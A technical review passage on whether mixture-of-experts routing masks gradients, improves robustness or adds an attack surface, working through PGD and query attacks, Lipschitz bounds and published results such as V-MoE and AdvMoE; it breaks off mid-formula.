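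### When the router's own gradient vanishes

In some models the gate-weight term disappears, leaving only the expert term. This happens, for example, in a layer with $k = 1$ that rescales its gate weights to add up to 1. The single chosen expert always has a weight of exactly 1, so the weight's derivative is zero. The jump is also largest in this case, because the output changes by the full difference between the two experts when the router switches between them.

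Model builders have reason to avoid this design because it also cuts the router off from the main training signal. Liu, Gao and Chen (2023), in *Sparse Backpropagation for MoE Training*, tested a version of Switch Transformer ($k = 1$) that did not multiply the expert's output by the gate weight. It trained markedly worse than the normal version, and with six experts it became less stable. Rescaling does no such harm when $k$ is larger, because the chosen experts' weights can still change relative to each other. The model in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026), for example, rescales the weights of two experts.

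The gate-weight term also shrinks when the softmax saturates, with one expert taking almost all the weight. In Time-MoE's formula, the product $g_1 g_2$ is 0.25 when the two scores are equal, about 0.007 when they differ by 5, and less than 0.0001 when they differ by 10. But saturation also makes the nearest boundary less important. If the second expert has a weight of 0.007, replacing it with a third changes the output by only 0.007 times the difference between their outputs. The jump becomes large only if the leading expert drops out, and its score would have to fall a long way first.

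The third cause is software. A programmer can detach the router, so that the software treats the gate weights as constants when it computes gradients. Unlike the exact gradient derived above, the resulting gradient is wrong even for tiny changes to the input. Anyone can detect the error by changing the input very slightly and comparing the measured change in the loss with the change predicted from the gradient. Detaching differs from freezing the router, which *DenseMixer* describes as common in fine-tuning. Freezing stops updates to the router's parameters but need not affect the gradient with respect to the input.

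Some training code deliberately returns a gradient other than the exact one. *Intern-S1-Pro* (2026) describes a scientific model with about a trillion parameters that selects experts as usual but computes the router's gradient as if all experts had taken part. This is a straight-through estimator, a method that replaces the derivative of a hard choice with that of a smoother function. An attacker who differentiated this code would get the substitute gradient, which may be more or less useful than the exact one.

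### Router noise

Shazeer and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the router's scores in training, and the model learned the size of the noise for each expert. *MEOX* (2026), which describes a model for satellite images, draws separate Gaussian noise for every token and expert. Switch Transformer multiplies each score by a random factor, which was between 0.9 and 1.1 in the experiments of Liu and colleagues. If this noise stays on during an attack, then from run to run the same input can take different routes and the gradient changes. This is the stochastic form of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues describe.

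The obvious remedy is to average the gradient over many runs, but this leaves out the selection term. Suppose the noise leads to route $i$ with probability $P_i(x)$, and the loss on that route is $L_i(x)$. The expected loss is $\sum_i P_i L_i$, and its gradient is

$$\sum_i P_i \nabla L_i + \sum_i L_i \nabla P_i.$$

Averaging the ordinary gradients gives only the first sum. The attacker needs the second sum, which measures how the input changes the chance of taking a more harmful route. An attacker can estimate it with REINFORCE, which multiplies each run's loss by the gradient of the log-probability of the route taken. Liu and colleagues note that this estimate is correct on average but varies so much between runs that it works poorly in MoE training.

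Noise smooths the loss only near a routing boundary. With Switch Transformer's random factors and a top score of 2, another expert can be selected only if its score is above about 1.64. Farther from the boundary, the route never changes and the second sum is zero. Most evaluations don't include this noise, because it is normally turned off after training.

### Many layers and residual connections

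A transformer adds each layer's output to its input. If $J_l$ is the derivative of what layer $l$ adds, the gradient through the whole stack is a product of factors $I + J_l$. The identity matrix $I$ gives the gradient a direct path around every router. Some models also have a shared expert that processes every token, such as the one in *A Persistent State for Auditable Mixture-of-Experts Routing*, which adds another path that does not depend on selection. A router therefore cannot block the whole gradient in such a model, even if someone detaches it from the gradient computation.

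Stacking layers makes the pattern of regions far more complicated. Each Time-MoE router selects one of 28 pairs of experts, so a single token has up to $28^{12}$, or about $2 \times 10^{17}$, possible routes through the 12 layers. A change of experts in one layer alters the input to the next, which can change the selection there too. The boundaries that Tran Huu and colleagues analyse are flat in the space of vectors entering a given layer, but they are curved in the space of original inputs.

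With so many selections, an attack is also likely to change at least one. If a step changed each of Time-MoE's 1,536 selections with a probability of only 0.1%, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change would be about 78%. But a change at one token in one layer may barely affect the forecast, since the residual connection carries the rest of the signal past that layer. Such small jumps make the loss surface rough without hiding its overall slope, so PGD may still work well. Hiding a very harmful input requires a large jump, or many small ones that add up in the same direction.

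### What the missing term costs in training

The selection term has received more attention in research on training, because a router learns from the same truncated gradient. Panda, Baherwani and colleagues (2025), in *Dense Backpropagation Improves Training for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts*, point out that ordinary top-k routing in effect treats every unchosen expert's output as zero when it updates the router. *VER* (2025), a paper on a vision model for robots, reaches a similar conclusion. The update compares each chosen expert's output with the layer's combined output but makes no such comparison for unchosen experts. The router may therefore keep ignoring an expert that would have reduced the loss.

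Several methods try to restore the missing information, and their results give some idea of its value:

| Method | How it fills the gap | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| SparseMixer (Liu and colleagues) | Estimates the missing term from the expert that did run | Translation score rose from 28.17 to 28.72 with two experts |
| Default MoE (Panda and colleagues) | Uses each unchosen expert's average past output | Average benchmark score rose from 42.2 to 43.4 |
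| *DenseMixer* | Runs the unchosen experts during training | Average score of a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 35.4 to 38.4 |

SparseMixer also reached the same training performance with 40–50% fewer updates, and Default MoE needed 9% fewer tokens to reach a given perplexity. In the *DenseMixer* experiment, running all the experts but keeping the conventional gradient gave a score of only 36.1, so most of the gain came from the better gradient. *ProbMoE* (2026), a more recent proposal for differentiable routing, uses DenseMixer as a point of comparison and describes it as letting gradients reach every expert in training without changing how the finished model selects experts.

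The gains are not uniform. *ReMoE* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2024) found that a later version of SparseMixer did slightly worse on average than ordinary top-k routing, scoring 38.4 against 39.7. The paper's own method, which makes the gate weights continuous, scored 40.0. In all these studies, ordinary top-k models trained reasonably well without the missing term.

These results apply only indirectly to attacks. Training averages the loss over many inputs, and a small change to the router's parameters moves some of them across a boundary. The selection term therefore affects the average loss, and leaving it out makes the training gradient inaccurate. An attacker starts from one input, where the selection term is zero unless the input lies exactly on a boundary. The attacker's gradient is accurate but covers only the current route. The modest training gains suggest that routers can learn well from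 that limited information, but they do not show that PGD can find the worst input within a budget, which may lie on a route that seldom mattered during training.

### A worked example with two experts

A model with one input number and two experts is enough to show how an exact gradient can mislead. The input starts at 0, and the attacker may move it anywhere from −1 to 1. The router sends inputs up to 0.4 to expert A and larger ones to expert B, with $k = 1$, and the loss is

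$$L(x) = \begin{cases} 0.2 - 0.1x & \text{if } x \le 0.4 \quad \text{(expert A)} \\ 1 + 0.5x & \text{if } x > 0.4 \quad \text{(expert B)}. \end{cases}$$

At the starting point the loss is 0.2 and its gradient is −0.1. PGD moves left to increase the loss and finishes at −1, where the loss is 0.3. The worst allowed input is at the other end, where expert B gives a loss of 1.5. PGD's progress would not reveal the mistake, because the gradient never vanishes, the loss rises steadily, and extra steps don't change the result.

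The table shows what other methods would find at the same starting point.

| Method, starting at 0 | Result | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient | −0.1 | Left |
| Finite difference, step 0.001 | −0.1 | Left |
| Finite difference, step 0.5 | +2.1 | Right |
| Trial step of 0.3 to the right | Loss drops to 0.17 | Left |
| Trial step of 0.5 to the right | Loss rises to 1.25 | Right |
| Gradient of the noise-averaged loss, standard deviation 0.1 | −0.10 | Left |
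| Gradient of the noise-averaged loss, standard deviation 0.5 | +0.63 | Right |

ZOO estimates gradients with finite differences. With a tiny step, these estimates measure the same local slope that PGD uses, so if routing masks Time-MoE's gradient, ZOO should fail along with PGD even with unlimited queries. Comparing only PGD and ZOO would miss this kind of masking.

SimBA's trial steps can cross the boundary only if they are long enough. A step of 0.5 reaches expert B, but a step of 0.3 stays with expert A, so SimBA also moves left.

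The noise-averaged loss is the mean of $L$ over random Gaussian changes to the input (the calculation extends the two formulas beyond −1 and 1). Its slope at 0 has three parts: A's slope weighted by the chance of landing in A's region, B's slope weighted by the chance of landing in B's, and the jump of 1.04 at the boundary multiplied by the probability density there. For a standard deviation of 0.5, this is

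$$0.788 \times (-0.1) + 0.212 \times 0.5 + 1.04 \times 0.579 \approx 0.63.$$

Almost all of it comes from the jump. An attacker who averaged the model's exact gradients over the same random points would get only the first two parts, or about 0.03. To include the jump, the attacker has to use the losses, for example by averaging each point's loss multiplied by the random change that produced it. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the noise rarely reaches the boundary, and even the correct loss-based estimate points left. The direction reverses at a standard deviation of about 0.155.

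Random restarts are a simpler solution. Expert B handles 30% of the allowed range, so PGD from a uniformly random starting point reaches the maximum 30% of the time. With ten independent starts, at least one succeeds 97% of the time. An evaluator who ran PGD only once, from the clean input, would miss the problem and call the model robust.

### The same example with 128 inputs

Random restarts work so well here because the example has only one input number. Suppose the model instead reads 128 numbers, each of which starts at 0 and can move anywhere from −1 to 1, and let $x$ in the formulas be their average. PGD still wrongly moves all of them to −1. But the average of 128 independent random numbers in this range is almost always close to 0, and the chance that it exceeds 0.4 is below one in a trillion. Even a million random starts would almost certainly fail, although the attacker could reach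 expert B by raising every number by 0.5.

Random noise has the same weakness. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 on each number moves the average by about 0.044, far less than the 0.155 needed to reverse the direction. A query attack that changes one number at a time does no better, because each step moves the average by at most 1/128. The attack must change many numbers together to find expert B.

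This may be partly why wavelets were SimBA's most effective directions in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, since a broad wavelet shifts many neighbouring time points at once. But a forecasting model without a router might also be more sensitive to broad changes than to isolated ones. How closely Time-MoE resembles the 128-number example depends on how many time points influence each routing decision. If one or two points largely determine a token's experts, random restarts are much more likely to succeed.

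### Continuous routing can mislead too

The jump makes the example easy to analyse, but a smooth switch can mislead PGD in the same way. Let the weight of expert B rise gradually from 0 to 1 around the boundary, following a sigmoid of slope 20:

$$q(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-20(x - 0.4)}}, \qquad L(x) = (1 - q)(0.2 - 0.1x) + q\,(1 + 0.5x).$$

This loss has a gradient everywhere, and the gradient reflects both experts. At 0, however, B's weight is only 0.0003 and the gradient is about −0.094, so PGD still moves left. Smoothing helps a little, because PGD now succeeds from any starting point above about 0.14, which raises the success rate of a random start from 30% to 43%. With a gentler sigmoid of slope 5, the gradient at 0 is +0.39 and PGD moves in the correct direction. An attacker who knows how the router works could compute the gradient on such a softened copy and test the resulting input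 on the real model.

Making a model's routing continuous does not guarantee a useful gradient. Wang and colleagues replace top-k selection with a ReLU function, which sets negative scores to zero and uses positive ones directly as gate weights. An expert then enters or leaves the mixture only when its weight is near zero, for example when the weights change from (0.01, 0) to (0, 0.01), so the output no longer jumps. But while an expert's score is negative, its gate weight and that weight's derivative are both zero, so the gradient contains no information about what the expert would do. Tran Huu and colleagues propose blending in extra experts near a routing boundary, which also makes the output continuous but changes nothing for inputs farther away.

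Dense networks can also have loss surfaces like the one with the sigmoid, so this kind of masking doesn't require a router. Routing can explain Time-MoE's results only if it makes such surfaces more common or more severe than in a comparable dense model.

### What has to be true for routing to mask the gradient

The two-expert example depends on the boundary's position and each expert's loss, as changing one of these at a time shows. If the boundary lies at 1.2 instead of 0.4, no allowed input reaches expert B, and PGD's loss of 0.3 is the true maximum. If B gives the same loss as A, crossing the boundary does not increase the loss. If A's loss is $0.2 + 0.1x$, which rises to the right, PGD follows the gradient across the boundary and reaches a loss of 1.5.

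Routing can therefore mask the gradient only if boundaries lie inside the budget, the experts on either side differ enough to change the loss substantially, and the local slopes lead away from the more harmful side. The last condition is easier to meet with many inputs than the example suggests, because the slope can also run alongside the boundary, in which case following it doesn't take PGD across.

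The gate weights can help or hinder the attacker. If a smaller weight on a chosen expert would increase the loss, the gate-weight term pushes the input towards a lower score for that expert, and so towards the boundary where the router drops it; if a larger weight would increase the loss, the term pushes the input the other way. A top-1 model with rescaled weights has no such push, so PGD depends most on the slope of the chosen expert in that design.

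## Second view: mixtures of experts are more robust

On this view, a mixture of experts (MoE) is harder to mislead than a dense model, and an attack can do poorly because of that robustness rather than gradient masking. The idea goes back to a NeurIPS 2022 paper by Puigcerver and colleagues at Google Research. Larger networks are usually more robust but take more compute to run, so the team asked whether the parameters an MoE model adds with little extra compute also make it more robust.

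### The Lipschitz constant

Their theory measures robustness by the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast a function's output can change. For a function $f$, it is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

for every pair of inputs. Suppose that a classifier's score for the right class exceeds every other score by 2, and that each of these gaps has a Lipschitz constant of 4. Then no change to the input shorter than 0.5 can alter the answer, whatever method the attacker uses. A large constant proves much less, because the steep part of the function may lie far from any real input.

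Puigcerver and colleagues started from a theorem by Bubeck and Sellke. By this theorem, a model with $P$ parameters that memorises $N$ training points in $D$ dimensions must have a Lipschitz constant at least of the order of $\sqrt{ND/P}$. More parameters lower this minimum, although a particular model's constant may be far above it. The largest MoE model in the 2022 experiments has 9.6 times as many parameters as its dense counterpart, which lowers the minimum by a factor of about 3.1.

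A sparse layer whose output jumps at a routing boundary has no finite Lipschitz constant, because two inputs on opposite sides can be arbitrarily close together while their outputs differ by a fixed amount. Puigcerver and colleagues therefore analysed the smooth layer, which runs every expert, and their theory does not directly cover the top-k models that people use.

### The expert term and the router term

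For a smooth layer with experts $f_i$, router vectors $s_i$ and router probabilities $p_i$, they proved that

$$L_f \le \max_i L_{f_i} + \sup_x \Big\| \sum_i p_i(x)\, f_i(x)\,\big(s_i - \bar{s}(x)\big) \Big\|,$$

where $\bar{s}(x)$ is the average of the router vectors, weighted by the probabilities. The first term is the Lipschitz constant of the most sensitive expert. The second is the router's contribution. With two experts it is $p_1 p_2\, |f_1 - f_2|\, \|s_1 - s_2\|$, which has the same form as Time-MoE's gate-weight term. For given outputs, it is largest when the experts have equal weight, and it is zero if they agree.

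Multiplying both router vectors by 10 brings the smooth layer closer to a sparse one. The router term at the boundary becomes ten times as large, but occupies a strip about a tenth as wide. As the multiplier grows, the layer approaches top-1 routing and the term at the boundary grows without limit, unless the experts agree there. The case that a sparse model is robust therefore depends heavily on the experts agreeing at the boundaries, or on the attacker being unable to reach one.

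The router's design affects how easily a small change in its input switches the top expert. In *L2R* (2026), slight random noise in the router's input left the top expert unchanged in 97% of cases with an ordinary linear router. This fell to 67% with a router that first compressed its input and put no limit on the scores. Limiting the scores raised it to 98%. An attacker who chooses the direction of the change could switch experts more often than random noise does.

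### When dividing the data helps

To study the expert term, Puigcerver and colleagues assumed that the experts are linear and that each training point has a fixed expert. Expert $i$ fits its own inputs $X_i$ and targets $y_i$ by least squares, giving the weight vector $w_i^*$. A dense linear model fits all the data at once, giving $w^*$. The Lipschitz constant of a linear model is the length of its weight vector, so the dense model has a larger constant than the experts if $w^*$ is longer than their vectors.

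For $n$ experts, their main theorem is

$$\|w^*\|^2 \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big[\, \|w_i^*\| - a\,\|X^\top y\| - b \sum_{j \ne i} \|X_j^\top y_j\| \,\Big]_+^2 .$$

The brackets replace negative values with zero. $a$ measures how poorly each expert's data fit separate, mutually perpendicular subspaces, and $b$ measures how much the experts' data overlap in direction. If the data fit such subspaces perfectly, both are zero. If the experts' weight vectors also have equal lengths, each expert's Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\sqrt{n}$ times that of the dense model. With 32 experts, this bound is about 5.7 times smaller than the dense model's constant. As $a$ and $b$ grow, the guarantee weakens and eventually disappears.

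Puigcerver and colleagues illustrate the condition with two opposite cases, each with two subsets of data. In the first, the subsets are perpendicular. For example, one might contain the input (1, 0) and the other (0, 1), both with a target of 1. The experts learn the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1), each of length 1, while the dense model learns (1, 1), of length 1.41. All three models fit their data perfectly. The dense model is more sensitive because its output on the first input also responds to changes in the second coordinate, which the first expert doesn't use.

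In the second case, the subsets contain opposite inputs with the same targets. If the inputs are 1 and −1 and both targets are 1, the experts learn weights of 1 and −1. They fit the data perfectly, and together they compute the absolute value of the input. The dense model's best weight is 0. It now has the smaller Lipschitz constant, but this is of little use because the model always outputs 0 and misses both targets.

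The theorem also doesn't cover attacks that change the routing. In the perpendicular case, if the second target is −1 instead, the second expert's weights become (0, −1) and the dense model's become (1, −1). Suppose the router picks the expert whose coordinate is larger, and an attacker moves the first input from (1, 0) to (1, $t$). The routed model's output stays at 1 until $t$ reaches 1, while the dense model's falls steadily to 0. Just past 1, the router switches and the routed output jumps to −1. The expert weights are as short as before, but the attacker has changed the routed output by 2 and the dense output by only 1.

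A second theorem, in an appendix, does not require perpendicular data. It shows that the experts have smaller Lipschitz constants than the dense model if the relationships they have to learn differ enough from one another. But the directions of the inputs still matter. If every expert's inputs were spread out in the same way, the dense solution would be a weighted average of the experts' solutions. A weighted average of vectors cannot be longer than the longest of them, so the dense model could not be more sensitive than the most sensitive expert.

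### Vision transformers under PGD

Puigcerver and colleagues compared two kinds of image classifier. ViT-B/32 is a dense vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. V-MoE-B/32 has the same 12-layer design but replaces every second feed-forward block with a sparse MoE layer that routes each patch to 2 of 32 experts. They also trained ViT-B++/32, a larger dense model about as accurate as the MoE model, and versions of V-MoE with fewer experts. They pretrained all the models on JFT-300M, Google's private image collection, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet, a public benchmark with 1,000 classes.

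| Model | Parameters (millions) | Computation per image (GFLOPs) | Clean JFT-300M precision | Clean ImageNet error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 102 | 8.9 | 39.3% | 19.3% |
| ViT-B++/32 | 194 | 17.9 | 42.9% | 17.2% |
| V-MoE, 2 experts | 131 | 12.1 | 40.5% | 18.9% |
| V-MoE, 4 experts | 187 | 12.2 | 41.4% | 18.7% |
| V-MoE, 8 experts | 301 | 12.2 | 42.7% | 18.0% |
| V-MoE, 16 experts | 527 | 12.3 | 43.6% | 17.8% |
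| V-MoE, 32 experts | 981 | 12.4 | 43.5% | 17.8% |

A GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. JFT images can have several labels, so precision here is the share of images for which the model's top answer is one of the correct labels.

Under 40-step PGD, the 32-expert model made fewer errors than ViT-B/32 over a wide range of budgets, and both models' errors rose with the budget in much the same way. The larger dense model roughly matched the 32-expert model. Puigcerver and colleagues conclude that MoE models are more robust than dense models that use the same amount of computation, but V-MoE uses 39% more computation per image than ViT-B/32.

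V-MoE already made fewer errors than ViT-B/32 before any attack, and the dense model with similar clean accuracy did about as well as V-MoE under attack. The results therefore support the claim that routing improves accuracy, with or without an attack, without much extra compute. They give little reason to think that an MoE model is more robust than a dense model of equal clean accuracy.

AutoPGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its step size as it runs, gave the same ordering with 100 steps and was only slightly stronger than PGD. On JFT-300M with a budget of 0.001, PGD raised the share of wrong top answers for ViT-B/32 from 60.7% to 74.4%, and AutoPGD raised it to 75.7%. The fixed step size therefore did not seriously weaken PGD on this model, at least at that budget.

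Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet, with a 10-step PGD attack and a budget of 8/255, made both kinds of model more resistant to large changes. It also raised their error rates on clean images, to 51.7% for ViT-B/32 and 49.8% for V-MoE. V-MoE again did better over a wide range of budgets.

### The effect of more experts

The two-expert version of V-MoE is a useful control because it selects both experts for every patch, so it has gate weights but no routing boundaries. It also needs almost the same computation as the 32-expert version. Comparing these two versions comes closer to isolating the effect of sparse selection than comparing V-MoE with ViT-B/32, although the 32-expert version also has 7.5 times as many parameters as the two-expert version.

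On JFT-300M, accuracy under attack improved up to 16 experts and then stopped improving. Clean precision followed the same pattern. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all models with more than two experts did about equally well under attack. If sensitivity followed the theorem's best case of $1/\sqrt{n}$, going from 4 to 32 experts would reduce it by a factor of 2.8, which should make a visible difference. The theorem's ideal conditions probably do not hold in these models, which have nonlinear experts and learned routing.

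### Attacking the load-balancing loss

During training, V-MoE adds load-balancing terms to the loss to spread patches evenly among the experts. Each expert can process only a limited number of patches, and if too many arrive, the layer may skip the excess. An attacker might exploit this by crowding patches into a few experts. Puigcerver and colleagues tested this with an attack that maximised the classification loss and the load-balancing terms together, and found that it gave the attacker no significant advantage.

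This was a weak test, because the attack gave the load-balancing terms the same small weight as in training, 0.005 each. One of the terms is the squared ratio of the standard deviation to the mean of the experts' total router weights. With 32 experts it cannot exceed 31, so it adds at most 0.155 per layer to the attack's objective. By comparison, a classifier that spreads its probability evenly over ImageNet's 1,000 classes already has a classification loss of 6.9. Unbalancing the experts could therefore raise the objective only slightly, and a larger weight might have given a different result.

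### Routing changes and agreement between experts

Although the attacks did not single out V-MoE's router, they changed many of its choices. Puigcerver and colleagues measured the change for each patch as

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of experts chosen before and after the attack, and averaged this over all patches. Swapping one of two experts gives a value of 2/3, and swapping both gives 1. In layer 1, the first layer with experts, the highest average over all budgets was about 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under AutoPGD. If every affected patch swapped just one expert, these figures would mean that 30% and 75% of patches changed routes. Adversarial fine-tuning generally lowered the rates.

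V-MoE still kept its advantage over ViT-B/32, so Puigcerver and colleagues suggest that experts on either side of a routing boundary produce similar outputs there, and that switching experts therefore does little harm. They argue that the experts cannot be identical everywhere, because V-MoE would then be no more accurate than a dense model.

They present this as a hypothesis and did not compare the experts' outputs directly. The swapped expert may instead have had a low gate weight, so replacing it would matter little even if the two experts disagreed. The highest rates may also come from budgets at which the models had already lost most of their accuracy, so another routing change could do little further damage. To test the hypothesis, one could run both the chosen and the rejected expert on inputs near a boundary and measure how much their outputs differ.

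### Why the 2022 paper does not support gradient masking

Puigcerver and colleagues (2022) attribute robustness to experts that are less sensitive to changes in the input and agree near routing boundaries. They do not suggest that the router blocks or corrupts gradients. Zhang and colleagues cite this paper for their suggestion about Time-MoE's router.

The two explanations conflict, because routing can hide a harmful input from PGD only if the experts on either side of a boundary differ. The experiments also show no sign that PGD was unusually weak against V-MoE, whose errors rose much like the dense model's.

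But the experiments don't rule out masking either. The paper reports no query attack or transfer attack in the main text or appendices. AutoPGD uses the same gradient as PGD, so both lack information about the unchosen experts. According to the paper's formula, PGD also starts from the unaltered image, and the paper mentions no random restarts. Some of V-MoE's apparent advantage could therefore come from harmful inputs that both attacks missed. A query attack on the 2-expert and 32-expert versions would be a good test, but outsiders can't run it on the original models. Google released the code but not the models, because their training data is private.

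A proof of robustness would avoid the problem because it does not depend on an attack finding harmful inputs. *CertMoE* (2026) proposes one for MoE language models, with a budget that limits how many parts of the input may change. For each layer, it first finds a budget within which the chosen experts stay inside a somewhat larger pool. It then finds a budget within which a sub-network built from these pools keeps giving the same answer. The smallest of these budgets is safe for the whole model, except for a small probability of error that adds up over the steps. With 12 layers and a 0.1% chance of error at each of the 13 steps, the guarantee would hold with at least 98.7% probability. Like the bound from 2022, this approach requires both a stable router and robust experts.

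### Evidence that does not depend on gradients

Random noise does not follow the gradient, so gradient masking cannot explain good performance under noise. In *Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise*, Sun, Nittala and Burkholz (2026) give a theoretical reason why MoE models might handle noise better than dense models, even without extra parameters. They assume that the input features fall into blocks and that each input uses only one block, while noise affects every block. A dense linear model also picks up noise from the irrelevant blocks, whereas an expert uses only its own block.

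For a block with signal variance $v$, noise variance $\sigma^2$, probability $p$ of being used and a true weight of 1, their formulas give the expected squared errors

$$\text{expert: } \frac{\sigma^2 v}{v + \sigma^2}, \qquad \text{dense model: } \frac{\sigma^2 v}{p v + \sigma^2}.$$

With four equally likely blocks, a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, the expert's error is 0.09 and the dense model's is 0.29, assuming perfect routing. Sun and colleagues also find that the dense model can do better when a disturbance in another block is strong enough to make the router choose the wrong expert. An attacker would look for this kind of disturbance.

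A V-MoE model and a larger dense transformer had almost equal accuracy on clean ImageNet pictures, at 84.8% and 84.3%. Under the strongest noise, V-MoE's accuracy fell to 59.7% and the dense model's to 46.6%. The 2022 experiments did not show such a large gap between models of similar clean accuracy. However, V-MoE received images 384 pixels across and the dense model received images only 224 across, so routing may not be the only cause.

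*MoE-RBench* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tested language models on collections of difficult questions about whether one sentence follows from another. For one collection, ANLI, people wrote questions that earlier models got wrong. Every model gets the same questions, so the test doesn't depend on the tested models' gradients. After training on similar questions, three MoE models scored 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points higher than their dense counterparts on ANLI, but only 0.2 to 1.3 points higher on ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the MoE models' larger total size does not fully explain their higher scores.

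The pairs were not perfectly matched. One of the MoE models was made by splitting up the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, while its dense counterpart was a separately trained 3-billion-parameter model. The questions were also a fixed set of hard ones, and nobody searched for inputs that would mislead these particular models, so the results give little evidence of how the models would handle the worst input near a given one.

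*Towards Adversarial Robustness of Model-Level Mixture-of-Experts Architectures for Semantic Segmentation* (2024) reports better resistance to transfer attacks for a mixture of two complete models that label traffic scenes, one specialised in cities and the other in motorways. The mixture also lost less accuracy than an ensemble under direct attack. That comparison is between ways of combining several models, so it cannot show how a sparse layer inside one model compares with a dense layer.

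### Expert layers in convolutional networks

In *Robust Experts*, Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025) tested sparse MoE layers in ResNets, image classifiers built from blocks of convolutional layers. They replaced either whole blocks or single convolutional layers with MoE layers, which usually had four experts, and the router chose one or more of them. They used CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images in 100 classes. They attacked the models with 20-step PGD and AutoPGD, and used 7-step PGD for adversarial training.

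With ordinary training, the MoE layers did little or nothing to improve accuracy under attack. With adversarial training, the best MoE models clearly beat the dense ones under both attacks without losing clean accuracy. A single MoE block near the end of the network worked best, and adding a second did not reliably help. For ResNet-18, robustness improved with up to eight experts and then declined, perhaps because each expert saw too few images.

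Without adversarial training, adding one or two routed layers with a few experts did not make the models look more robust. This suggests that routing on that scale does not mask gradients enough to make PGD fail. Time-MoE has 12 routed layers, so its routing could still interfere more with the attack.

Pavlitska and colleagues also compared two loss terms meant to spread images among the experts. An entropy loss worked fairly well and generally gave better accuracy under attack. The switch loss, from the Switch Transformer, failed to prevent routing collapse, in which the router favours a few experts.

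They then turned off the router and sent every image to the same expert. In three of the five adversarially trained ResNet-18 versions with switch loss, some single experts withstood PGD better than the full routed model. These experts classified about 25% of attacked images correctly in the versions with 4 and 16 experts, and about 22% in the version with 32. This was up to 7.5 points better than the dense ResNet-18. Chance variation in the test images is unlikely to explain that gap, since the standard error for an accuracy of 25% on CIFAR-100's 10,000 test images is about 0.4 points.

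Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that routing collapse concentrated the adversarial training on a few experts, making them more robust. This explains why an expert might beat the dense model, but not why it would beat the routed model that contains it. If the router had sent nearly every attacked image to that expert, the expert and the routed model would have scored about the same. Either the router sent images to less robust experts from the start, or the attack pushed images towards them, which an attack on a fixed expert cannot do.

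In both cases, the router made these models easier to attack. Measured accuracy rose when the router was turned off and the best expert was used for every input. If the router had been protecting the models by hiding harmful inputs from PGD, turning it off should have exposed those inputs and lowered accuracy. Some masking may still have occurred, because a fixed expert could be robust enough to outweigh the loss of that protection, and Pavlitska and colleagues ran no query attacks to check. But the experts' training explains these models' resistance better than the router does.

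## Third view: the router is an extra weakness

An attack on a dense model has to make one fixed computation go wrong, whereas an attack on a mixture of experts can also send the input to experts that handle it badly. On the third view, plain PGD scores therefore overstate the robustness of routed models. Most of the evidence comes from three studies that attack routers and experts separately. Other work shows that in some systems the route of an unaltered input can change.

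### Routers and pathways in AdvMoE

*Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2023) studies image classifiers in which each expert is a slice of a convolutional layer. By default, each layer has two experts, each half the layer's width, and a router picks one for each image. The experts chosen across all the layers form a pathway. An attacked image can mislead the routers, the pathway or both.

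Ordinary adversarial training worked badly on these models. On CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small images in ten classes, the routed ResNet-18 classified 45.6% of images correctly under 50-step PGD, while a dense network the size of a single pathway classified 48.1% correctly. Pavlitska and colleagues, by contrast, found that one or two routed layers with larger experts made their adversarially trained models more robust.

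To find the cause, Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained the parts separately. They took an ordinarily trained routed model, which had 0% accuracy under PGD, and adversarially trained only its routers. The model's accuracy under attack rose to 37.6%, although the experts' parameters had not changed. PGD left every expert choice unchanged for 76.3% of the test images, but the model still misclassified more than half of those. From the published figures, about 45% of all images failed with no change of route and about 18% failed with a changed route, so the attack on this model worked mostly through the experts.

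Training the experts as well improved overall robustness, but attacks then changed the routers' choices more often. They concluded that ordinary adversarial training fails because routers and experts do not adapt to each other.

Their method, AdvMoE, treats training as two nested problems. With $\phi$ for the routers' parameters, $\psi$ for the rest of the network and $\ell$ for a loss that covers clean and attacked images, it seeks

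$$\min_{\psi}\ \ell\big(\psi, \phi^*(\psi)\big), \qquad \phi^*(\psi) = \arg\min_{\phi}\ \ell(\psi, \phi).$$

Each round of training updates the routers on one batch of attacked images while the experts stay fixed, then updates the experts on another batch while the routers stay fixed. Each update needs its own attack, so training takes about twice as much computation as usual.

The table shows the robust accuracy, in percent, of AdvMoE and an adversarially trained dense network under PGD and then under AutoAttack. AutoAttack is a standard set of attacks that combines stronger gradient methods with a query attack called Square Attack.

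| Data and network | Dense, PGD | AdvMoE, PGD | Dense, AutoAttack | AdvMoE, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 50.13 | 51.83 | 44.72 | 45.13 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | 51.75 | 55.73 | 45.13 | 45.89 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 27.23 | 28.05 | 23.11 | 23.33 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet | 27.90 | 28.82 | 23.45 | 23.57 |

AdvMoE leads the dense network by 0.8 to 4.0 points under PGD but by only 0.1 to 0.8 points under AutoAttack. The smallest lead is within the variation between training runs. Training with ten attack steps instead of two gave the same pattern on CIFAR-10, where leads of 1.3 and 3.8 points under PGD shrank to about 0.2 points each under AutoAttack.

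PGD therefore overestimated AdvMoE's robustness more than the dense network's, as expected with mild gradient masking. AdvMoE's remaining advantage is mainly efficiency, since it roughly matches the dense network while using 67–72% less computation per image.

### An attack that ignores the router

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, asked which component is easier to attack. Their experts are four complete image classifiers, and a single router picks one of them for each image. If $a_i$ is the gate weight of expert $i$ and $f_i$ its output, the three attacks look for a change $\delta$ that maximises the loss of one of these expressions:

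$$\text{whole model: } \sum_i a_i(x+\delta)\, f_i(x+\delta)$$

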